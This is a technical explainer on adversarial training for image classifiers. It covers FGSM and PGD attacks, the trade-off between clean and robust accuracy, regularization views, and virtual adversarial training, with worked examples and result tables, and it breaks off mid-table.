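# Adversarial training used to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs

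## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and clean accuracy

Adversarial training trains machine-learning models on inputs deliberately altered to make the models fail. At each step, a program searches for a small change to the input that worsens the current model's output as much as possible, and the model then trains on the changed input. The method is best known as a defence that makes image classifiers much harder to fool but usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary, unaltered images. A smaller group of methods uses the same harmful changes to improve models on ordinary inputs: virtual adversarial training, AdvProp for images, and FreeLB and SMART for language models. These methods also bear on the wider question of whether research on a model's worst failures ends up improving its general abilities.

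Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, often millions of numbers, to lower the *loss*, which measures how wrong the model's output is on a training example. The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves each parameter a small step against its slope. With the parameters held fixed, the same calculation can give one slope for each pixel of an input image. The attacks described below start from those pixel slopes.

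A model with enough parameters can *overfit*, which means it lowers its training loss partly by memorizing random details of the training examples and then does worse on new ones. A *regularizer* is anything added to training to improve performance on unseen data rather than to fit the training data better. Two standard regularizers are weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

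### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied, they could take a correctly classified image, change it by an amount that was hard to see, and get a wrong answer. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, by a search for the change that most harms the model's output. (Their own search ran the other way round: it fixed a wrong label and looked for the smallest change that produced it.)

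The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change allowed to an input. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of the change, so budgets under different norms can't be compared directly. Under the L∞ norm, ε limits the change to each pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Under the L2 norm, ε limits the straight-line length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image, so moving all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7. The common L2 budget on that dataset is 0.5, less than a third of that length.

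*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on unaltered test inputs, and *robust accuracy* is accuracy on test inputs that an attacker has perturbed within a stated budget. They reflect a more general distinction between *average-case* performance, which is how a model does on typical inputs in some set, and *worst-case* performance, which is how it does on the most harmful ones. For example, suppose the budget allows exactly 100 altered versions of each of ten test images. A model correctly classifies every version of four images and 99 versions of each of the other six. Its accuracy over all 1,000 versions is 99.4%, but its accuracy is only 40% against an attacker who always picks a misclassified version where one exists.

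The gap is wider in real networks. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (pixels run from 0 to 1) caused no errors, but adversarial changes built for that network, with an average size of 0.058, caused errors on every image.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the way small changes add up across many input dimensions. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose every weight has size 0.05, and an attacker changes each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that raises the output. The output then rises by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the output typically shifts by about 0.35, which is 28 times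 less. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

### The fast gradient sign method and PGD

That argument led directly to a cheap attack, the *fast gradient sign method*. It changes an input *x* with correct label *y* in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

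Here *L* is the loss, θ stands for the parameters, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. With ε = 8, a pixel at 100 goes to 108 if raising it would raise the loss and to 92 if lowering it would, however steep the slope. This is the most harmful change within the L∞ budget for a linear classifier with two classes, but it only approximates that change for a deep network, because the slopes change as the pixels change.

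*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) deals with this by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the slopes each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the budget whenever a step leaves it. For an L∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. For example, if α = 2 and ε = 8, and a pixel that started at 100 is now at 107, a step that raises it to 109 is clipped back to 108.

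Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) largely established PGD as the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to find much worse perturbations, though such perturbations might still exist.

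### Three training objectives

Ordinary training minimizes the *clean loss*, the average loss over unaltered examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

Mądry and colleagues replaced it with the *worst-case loss*. Each example now counts at the most harmful perturbation δ that the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

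This loss is useful for security because a small enough value on an example guarantees that no perturbation within the budget will fool the model on that example. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice training uses PGD to approximate it, then takes an ordinary parameter step on the altered image PGD produces. The model never trains on the unaltered image.

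The *mixed loss* adds the two together:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The older approach trains on a weighted sum of the losses on clean and adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in 2014 with equal weights and the fast gradient sign method as the attack. They tried no other weighting because their first guess worked well enough.

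### Early gains on MNIST

The first paper on adversarial examples reported that training on them can reduce ordinary test error. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it, and mixed it into the training set of a small MNIST network. The network's test error was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout. They saw improvements only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers and trained the layers above on the results. They called the finding preliminary, and their attack was too slow for much further experimentation.

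The fast gradient sign method removed that obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues started from a network that already used dropout, and adversarial training lowered its test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten images in the 10,000-image MNIST test set. They then enlarged the network from 240 units per layer to 1,600. The larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial training, with an error rate of 1.14%, but averaged 0.782% over five runs when trained adversarially. Some of that improvement may come from a new rule for when to stop training, introduced at the same time. They described 0.782% as the best result reported for networks that ignore the layout of the pixels, but statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79% achieved without adversarial examples. Robustness improved far more, with the error rate on fast-gradient-sign examples falling from 89.4% to 17.9%.

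The early evidence for better clean accuracy was real but limited, because it came from small networks on an easy dataset where very few errors remained.

### Losses on larger datasets

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced half the images in each batch with adversarial versions made by a one-step attack, and gave those a lower weight in the loss. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%, but the training protected the model only against other one-step attacks. The strongest multi-step attack they tried, at a perturbation budget of 16, reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 1.5%.

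Training networks to resist multi-step attacks reduced clean accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on the worst-case loss with a perturbation budget of 8. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 45.8%. They also found that small networks trained this way could end up giving every image the same label, even where ordinary training produced an accurate classifier.

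Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy even more on ImageNet. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a 152-layer network only on PGD images with a perturbation budget of 16. Its clean accuracy was 62.32%, compared with 78.91% after ordinary training. A version with extra layers designed to resist the attack lost less accuracy, scoring 79.08% after ordinary training and 65.30% after adversarial training. Each parameter update came after 30 attack steps, so training took roughly 30 times as much computation, or about 52 hours on 128 GPUs for the plain network.

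By the following year, the commonly cited losses in clean accuracy were about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), which introduced AdvProp, cites both figures. Mądry and colleagues had a slightly smaller loss on CIFAR-10, 7.9 points. Neither figure is fixed. When the AdvProp team trained a mid-sized network only on PGD images with a budget of 4, its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 78.2% instead of 81.7%, a loss of 3.5 points.

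Robust models still tend to have lower clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinarily trained models of the same or the nearest available architecture. For models trained under L∞ budgets, the mean loss in clean accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the matches use a related architecture rather than the same one, so these figures are approximate. The robust models were also built to score well on robust accuracy, so the comparison is a good guide to how much clean accuracy is lost when defending a model, but a poor guide to what small perturbations could do for clean accuracy if that were the goal. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, still list the trade-off as a limit on the use of adversarial training in real applications.

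### Why the sign of the effect changes

The same kind of perturbation raises clean accuracy in some settings and lowers it in others. The choice of dataset can't fully explain this, because both results occur on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues gained accuracy there with a budget of 0.25, while Mądry and colleagues, with a budget of 0.3, saw accuracy fall from 99.2% to 98.8%. But Mądry and colleagues trained on the worst-case loss alone, used a 40-step attack, and had a convolutional network (one that exploits the layout of the pixels) with less room for improvement. Any of these could account for the difference.

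Kurakin and colleagues' explanation was that adversarial training may act as a regularizer, which would help a model that overfits and hurt one that already struggles to fit its training data, as ImageNet models did at the time. An experiment in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) supports this. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when the training set was large. With the full dataset, training against stronger attacks led to lower clean accuracy, and including clean images in each batch did not eliminate the decline.

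Dataset size is probably not the full explanation. Tsipras and colleagues also constructed an artificial task in which clean and robust accuracy conflict even with unlimited data. AdvProp later raised clean accuracy on the full ImageNet dataset by normalizing clean and adversarial images separately, so a large dataset does not rule out a gain.

Better generalization was an aim of adversarial training from the start, which complicates the idea that these methods "repurposed" a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues called their objective "an effective regularizer", and *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (2015) set out to show that adversarial training could regularize a network on its own, without dropout. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues defined adversarial training as having either of two purposes, robustness or lower test error on clean inputs. A survey by Akhtar,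 Mian and colleagues, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), defined it by robustness alone. Virtual adversarial training continues the original work on regularization, so calling it a repurposed defence gets the order of events wrong. The term suits AdvProp much better, because its inventors took the PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues had used to build robust models and tuned its strength for accuracy on clean images.

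## How a worst-case perturbation acts as a penalty

Training a model on the most harmful perturbation within a budget is close to training it on clean inputs with an extra penalty for sensitivity to small input changes, which is why adversarial training can act as a regularizer. The form of the penalty gives some idea of when adversarial training should raise or lower clean accuracy, though researchers still disagree about why it so often lowers it.

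### From the worst-case loss to a gradient penalty

Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the same list of pixel slopes that the fast gradient sign method uses. For a small change δ, the new loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta$$

The product g · δ multiplies each pixel's slope by the change in that pixel and adds up the results. An attacker wants to make it as large as the budget allows. Under an L∞ budget, the best attack is the fast gradient sign step, which raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. That sum is the L1 norm of *g*. Under an L2 budget, the best attack points the whole change along *g*, and the loss rises by ε times the L2 norm of *g*. For any norm,

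$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon \|g\|_*$$

The last term contains the *dual norm* of *g*, which is the largest value g · δ can take when δ has size 1 or less.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the average of the clean and adversarial losses, which Goodfellow and colleagues used as their objective, equals the clean loss plus ε/2 times the dual norm of the input gradient, to a first approximation. Training with the fast gradient sign method therefore penalizes the L1 norm of the input gradient, even without an explicit penalty term in the code.

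The same budget can produce very different penalties on different datasets. In a newly initialized network, the L1 norm of *g* grows with the square root of the number of input values. A typical ImageNet input, at 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same change per pixel produces about seven times the penalty at the start of training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the norm still grew with input size after training unless the regularization was strong.

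The approximation holds only while ε is small enough for the slopes to stay roughly constant, and the usual budgets may already be too large. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compared a gradient penalty with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Under a PGD attack, the network trained with the gradient penalty was 21.3% accurate and the adversarially trained one was 43.5% accurate. A better-tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap, but PGD training at that budget probably does more than the first-order formula describes.

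### A worked example

For linear classifiers the result is exact, because their slopes never change. Logistic regression gives an input *x* the score w · x + b, where *w* holds one weight per input value and *b* is a constant. With labels of +1 and −1, the *margin* is the label times the score, so a positive margin means a correct answer. An L∞ attacker can lower the margin by exactly ε times the L1 norm of the weights. As Goodfellow and colleagues showed, the worst-case loss is therefore

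$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\left(y(w \cdot x + b) \, - \, \epsilon \|w\|_1\right)}\right)$$

Suppose the weights are (3, −1), *b* is zero, the input is (1, 1) and the label is +1. The margin is 3 − 1 = 2 and the loss is 0.127. With ε = 0.1, the attacker changes the input to (0.9, 1.1). The margin falls to 2.7 − 1.1 = 1.6, and the loss rises to 0.184. The slopes of the loss at the original input are −0.358 and 0.119, and their absolute values add up to 0.477. The first-order formula therefore gives 0.127 + 0.1 × 0.477 = 0.175, slightly below the true 0.184.

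The penalty sits inside the loss, so its effect depends on how well the model already handles the example. With the same weights and budget, three different margins give:

| Margin | Clean loss | Worst-case loss | Rise under attack | Average rise from random ±0.1 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0037 | 0.0012 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.184 | 0.057 | 0.005 |
| −2 | 2.127 | 2.487 | 0.360 | 0.005 |

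The penalty almost disappears where the model is confident and correct, and is largest where the model is wrong. Ordinary L1 weight decay adds the same multiple of the weights' L1 norm however well the model fits, and Goodfellow and colleagues found it much harder to use. On MNIST, adversarial training worked well with a budget of 0.25, but even an L1 weight decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer kept training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but brought no benefit. They also warned that adversarial training makes underfitting worse, which fits the bottom row of the table, because a model that gets many examples wrong incurs the full penalty on them.

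Deep networks behave similarly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with perturbation budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8. Larger budgets greatly increased errors on the 10,000 hardest training images but barely changed them on the 10,000 easiest. The networks fitted the hard images late in training, apparently by memorizing their labels, and robust accuracy on test images fell at the same time.

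### Why random noise is a weaker penalty

Random changes of the same size raise the loss much less on average. If each coordinate in the worked example moves by +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the four equally likely outcomes change the margin by 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4, so two of them lower the loss. The average rise in loss is about 0.005, roughly a tenth of the rise under attack.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the general result for small noise. Noise with an average of zero has no first-order effect, because upward and downward changes cancel. What remains depends on the noise variance, η². For a network with outputs *y*ₖ and a squared-error loss, training with noise is equivalent to adding this penalty, averaged over the inputs:

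$$\frac{\eta^2}{2} \sum_k \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

The full expansion also contains a curvature term, which could be negative. Bishop showed that this term drops out at the minimum, because the output of a flexible enough network matches the average target there. *Tikhonov regularization* is the general name for penalties on a function's squared derivatives. For the loss in logistic regression, Bishop's formula divides each squared slope by p(1 − p), where *p* is the predicted probability. In the worked example, this gives a rise of 0.00525, compared with 0.00527 from averaging the four outcomes directly.

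Noise differs from an attack in how its effect shrinks with the budget. Halving ε to 0.05 cuts the rise under attack to 0.026, a little under half, but cuts the rise from noise to 0.0013, a quarter. Noise also spreads its penalty over every input direction, while an attack goes for the most harmful one. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, argued that equal smoothing in all directions makes little sense when a model is oversensitive in only some of them. (Their own penalty measures changes in the model's output distribution and, like Bishop's, starts at second order, but it targets the most sensitive direction.)

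Random noise could still act as a regularizer. In the example, random changes of about ±0.32 would raise the average loss as much as the attack does with ±0.1. With thousands of pixels, far more of the random changes cancel, so the noise would need to be larger still.

### Older versions of the same idea

Penalties on input sensitivity are much older than adversarial examples. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) reasoned that a network should do better on new data if small changes to an input did not change its output. They added a term to the loss based on the network's gradients with respect to its input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that training on L2 attacks is equivalent to double backpropagation to first order.

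Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved an exact equivalence for support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier. These use the *hinge loss*, which is 1 minus the margin, or zero once the margin reaches 1. The standard version also adds a penalty of c‖w‖ to prevent overfitting. Xu and colleagues showed that minimizing the hinge loss with this penalty is equivalent to minimizing the worst-case hinge loss without it, when an attacker can change the training inputs by a total of *c* across the whole training set, with each change measured in the dual norm. The proof assumes that no linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly, so at least one example is always misclassified. The attacker can raise the total loss by c‖w‖ by changing only that example, and dividing the change among several examples can't raise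 it further.

They offered this to explain why regularization works. A test example resembles a slightly perturbed copy of some training example, so a classifier that tolerates the perturbation should get both right. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) has a similar result for linear regression, where fitting against independent worst-case changes to each input feature is equivalent to the Lasso, which penalizes the L1 norm of the weights.

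Adversarial training is harsher than training with a shared budget, because every example gets its own budget. With 50,000 training examples, that allows 50,000 times as much total change. Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too conservative. Their theorem is a good argument for using some worst-case perturbation as a regularizer, but it doesn't justify the budgets used in robust training.

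### When the penalty should help

The penalty pushes a model towards outputs that stay constant around each training example. That should raise clean accuracy if the correct output is nearly constant there and the model has too little data to learn this without the penalty. The potential gain is smaller when data is plentiful. A larger perturbation budget also makes the penalty more likely to suppress differences in output that the model needs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the last few points of test accuracy came with a considerable increase in the network's gradients, so a gradient penalty may make those points harder to gain.

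Model size matters too. Yang and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST with TRADES, a 2019 method that adds a smoothness penalty to the clean loss, which penalizes changes in the output when the input is perturbed. At the strongest setting they tried, clean accuracy in the smaller network fell from 99.20% to 97.54%. In the larger network, clean accuracy went from 99.51% to 99.59%, a difference of eight test images, while robust accuracy rose from 86.0% to 98.7%. This fits the argument of *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019), which constructs tasks where accuracy and robustness conflict only among simple classifiers.

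### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

In the artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, no model, however large, can be both highly accurate and highly robust. For example, each input might have 10,001 features and a label of +1 or −1. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other 10,000 is 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these weak features is nearly useless alone, but the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average has the correct sign more than 99% of the time.

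An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, so their average has the wrong sign more than 99% of the time. The first feature is always close to +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

The margin formula shows why adversarial training drops the weak features. A weight of size *w* on one of them adds 0.03*w* to the average margin, but the attack subtracts 0.06*w*. If the budget were below 0.03, each weak feature would add more than the attack subtracts, so in this task the size of the budget determines whether the model stops using useful information.

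Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. They suggested that image classifiers also rely on many weak, easily manipulated features, and that robust training lowers clean accuracy by taking those features away.

### Too little data

The task depends on perturbations that reverse most of the evidence for the correct label. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, objected that researchers normally choose image perturbations too small to change the right answer. They also pointed out that Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network classified every training image correctly, clean and perturbed, so it was flexible enough to do both and its problem was with new images.

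They showed how this can happen with a function shaped like a staircase. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the function is flat around each one and then steps up to the next. Ordinary training on a few examples finds a straight line, which fits all the whole numbers well. Adversarial training has to make the fitted function flat around every training example, which produces an irregular staircase with large errors between them. With 40 examples, the robust fit was much worse than the ordinary one, but with 25,000 it was better. When they made the true function flat everywhere, the robust fit was also the simpler one, and adversarial training helped at every sample size.

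On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss in clean accuracy shrank as they added training images. This is nearly the reverse of what Tsipras and colleagues had reported, which was that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when the training set was small. The two groups also disagreed about MNIST, where Raghunathan and colleagues found a gain with few images that shrank to zero but never became a loss. They attributed the difference to a better initialization. So scarce data alone doesn't predict a gain. It also matters whether keeping the function constant around the examples makes it simpler or more complicated, which is hard to know in advance for real images.

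Even correctly labelled extra data can raise the error on ordinary inputs. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a linear regression that has three features and uses the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 0) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The fitted weights are all zero. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct value of 1 changes them to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 0.5. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. If both variances were 1, it would fall to 0.5.

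Their remedy was *robust self-training*, in which an ordinary model labels extra unlabelled data and a robust model then trains on both the original and the newly labelled data. They proved that this removes the trade-off in the linear case. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every sample size.

Adversarial training can lower even robust accuracy when there are very few training examples. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports this effect from larger perturbation budgets in experiments with 20 or 50 training examples. The models became slightly less susceptible to the attack, but their ordinary errors increased by more.

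### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues replied more directly to Tsipras and colleagues by measuring how far apart the classes are in real datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in L∞ distance, while the usual perturbation budget is 0.031. The other three datasets they checked also had gaps of more than twice the budget, except for a few duplicate or very noisy images.

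If every pair of classes is at least 2*r* apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than *r*. An image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2*r* from any other, so such a change leaves it within *r* of its own class and more than *r* from the rest. This argument doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' task, because the weak features there overlap heavily between the two classes.

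The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to learn one. The classifier needs the distance to every possible image of each class, and a training set contains only some of these images. Yang and colleagues' own networks fell well short of it. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 93.8% clean accuracy and adversarial training 83.5%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack was 50 points lower on test images than on training images, which supports the view that generalization is the main problem. Adding dropout helped, but the best clean accuracy among the robust networks was only 86.4%.

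The debate was still open in 2026. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes the trade-off to conflicts in the data and to features that are predictive but easy to manipulate. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, outside one special case, a simplified type of transformer, the architecture behind most language models, loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy at any non-zero budget, and that more data doesn't help. But Gaussian classes overlap, so the proof is compatible with Yang and colleagues' argument about well-separated images.

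Other recent experiments suggest that current training methods lose more clean accuracy than necessary. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains CIFAR-10 networks on a mixture of clean images and several perturbation budgets. Putting more weight on the clean images raised a smaller network's clean accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% and its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.5% to 44.9%. In a larger network, clean accuracy rose from 94.2% to 94.6% but robust accuracy fell from 48.3% to 46.6%. Wang and colleagues studied training images that a model only just classifies correctly. Cutting the perturbations on these images to a tenth of the usual budget, or removing them, hardly affected robust accuracy, but clean accuracy did change and was better with suitably small perturbations. Doing the same to the remaining images badly weakened the defence.

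## Virtual adversarial training: smoothing without labels

The fast gradient sign method and PGD perturb an image to raise the loss on its correct label, so neither works on unlabelled images. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed the need for labels by searching for the small change that most alters the model's own prediction, right or wrong. They called the method virtual adversarial training (VAT) because the model's current output takes the place of the label.

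VAT therefore suits *semi-supervised learning*, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Photographs are easy to collect, but labelling them usually takes human work.

### The penalty and the full objective

A classifier outputs a probability for each class. VAT measures how far a perturbation moves these probabilities with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

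$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. If a perturbation changes a two-class prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2), the divergence is 0.037. If it changes the prediction to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.226.

The virtual adversarial perturbation is the change within an L2 budget that makes the divergence largest:

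$$r_{\text{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; \text{KL}\left(p(\cdot|x, \hat\theta) \,\|\, p(\cdot|x+r, \hat\theta)\right)$$

Training then minimizes the ordinary loss on the labelled examples plus a smoothness penalty averaged over all *N* examples, labelled and unlabelled:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{\text{labelled}} L(\theta, x, y) \; + \; \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{\text{all}} \text{KL}\left(p(\cdot|x, \hat\theta) \,\|\, p(\cdot|x+r_{\text{vadv}}, \theta)\right)$$

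The weight α was 1 in all the main experiments, so ε was the only setting to tune. The symbol θ̂ stands for the current parameters, which the update treats as constants. Each step therefore moves the prediction on the perturbed input towards the prediction on the clean one, which serves as a fixed target. The update also ignores how the perturbation depends on the parameters. Both simplifications improved accuracy on new data.

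In a demonstration with two-dimensional data, Miyato and colleagues trained a small network on eight labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Early in training, the boundary between the predicted classes cut through clusters of unlabelled points. The penalty was high for points near the boundary because a small step there changed the prediction. Training therefore pushed the boundary into the empty space between clusters, and each cluster ended up with the label of the few labelled points inside it. The method relies on nearby inputs usually belonging to the same class.

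### Finding the perturbation

The fast gradient sign method can't find this perturbation. The divergence is zero when *r* is zero and can never be negative, so *r* = 0 is a minimum and all the slopes there are zero. The first useful term in the expansion is the second-order one:

$$\text{KL}\left(p(\cdot|x) \,\|\, p(\cdot|x+r)\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r$$

Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to *r*. Its eigenvectors are the directions that *H* stretches without turning, and each eigenvalue is the stretch factor along its eigenvector. The expression is largest when *r* has length ε and points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. The penalty is then about ½ε²λ₁.

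For a CIFAR-10 image, *H* has more than nine million entries, and the cost of computing its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of input values. VAT avoids building the matrix at all:

1. Draw a random direction *d* of length 1.
2. Move the input by ξ*d*, where ξ is tiny (10⁻⁶ in the experiments), and compute the gradient *g* of the divergence with respect to the perturbation at that point.
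3. Scale *g* to length ε and use it as the perturbation.

Step 2 works because the gradient is zero at the clean input. The gradient a short distance away along *d*, divided by that distance, is therefore approximately *Hd*. This is a *finite difference*, and it takes one backward pass. Multiplying by *H* stretches each component of *d* by its eigenvalue, so the component along the top eigenvector grows fastest. If *d* has equal components along two eigenvectors with eigenvalues of 10 and 1, their ratio is 10 to 1 after one multiplication and 100 to 1 after two. Repeating the multiplication is called *power iteration*.

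One iteration was enough. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues inferred that the largest eigenvalue of *H* was far larger than the next, though they warned that this might not hold for other data. The small number of classes also helps, because with ten classes *H* has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, however many pixels the image has.

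With *K* iterations, each update takes *K* + 2 backward passes: one for the labelled loss, *K* to find the perturbation and one for the penalty. When *K* = 1, an update takes three passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

### The two-class case

Logistic regression shows what the penalty does. If the model predicts the positive class with probability *p*, the Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue, p(1 − p)‖w‖², and its eigenvector points along the weights. The penalty is

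$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\, p(1-p)\, \|w\|_2^2$$

In the earlier example, with weights (3, −1) and a score of 2, the probability is 0.881, so p(1 − p) is 0.105, and the squared weight norm is 10. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the penalty is 0.00525. The exact divergence is 0.0057 if the perturbation lowers the score and 0.0048 if it raises it. The second-order formula gives the same value for both directions, so the random starting direction determines which one VAT uses.

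The penalty is largest at a score of 0, where it reaches 0.0125, and falls to about 0.0001 at a score of 6. It is the same at −2 as at 2 because it doesn't depend on the label. VAT pushes the boundary away from nearby inputs. Unlike adversarial training with labels, it has almost no effect on a confident mistake, which only the labelled loss can correct.

The formula resembles weight decay, with a strength that varies with the model's confidence. A more basic difference is that VAT's penalty depends only on the model's outputs. If each weight were written as the cube of a new parameter, weight decay on the new parameters would favour different models, but VAT's penalty would favour the same ones.

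With a random perturbation of the same length, only the part that lies along the weights changes the score, and in *n* dimensions that part accounts for an average of 1/*n* of the squared length. The average penalty is therefore

$$\frac{\epsilon^2\, p(1-p)\, \|w\|_2^2}{2n}$$

For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, the random perturbation's penalty is 784 times smaller, and the perturbation would have to be 28 times longer to match VAT's penalty. In a deep network, small random perturbations penalize the average of the eigenvalues of *H*, while VAT penalizes only the largest.

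### Comparison with random perturbations

Miyato and colleagues tested this difference with a random-noise control, which used the same loss but skipped the power iteration. In the MNIST experiment with full labels, they searched budgets of up to 50 for random noise but only up to 5 for VAT, so the noise had a chance to make up for its wasted length. The test errors, in per cent, were:

| Training data | No perturbation | Random | VAT |
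|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.67 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| MNIST, 1,000 labels | not reported | 1.58 | 1.27 |
| MNIST, 100 labels | not reported | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | not reported | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | not reported | 18.56 | 14.87 |

(SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. In the rows with limited labels, the remaining training images served as unlabelled data.)

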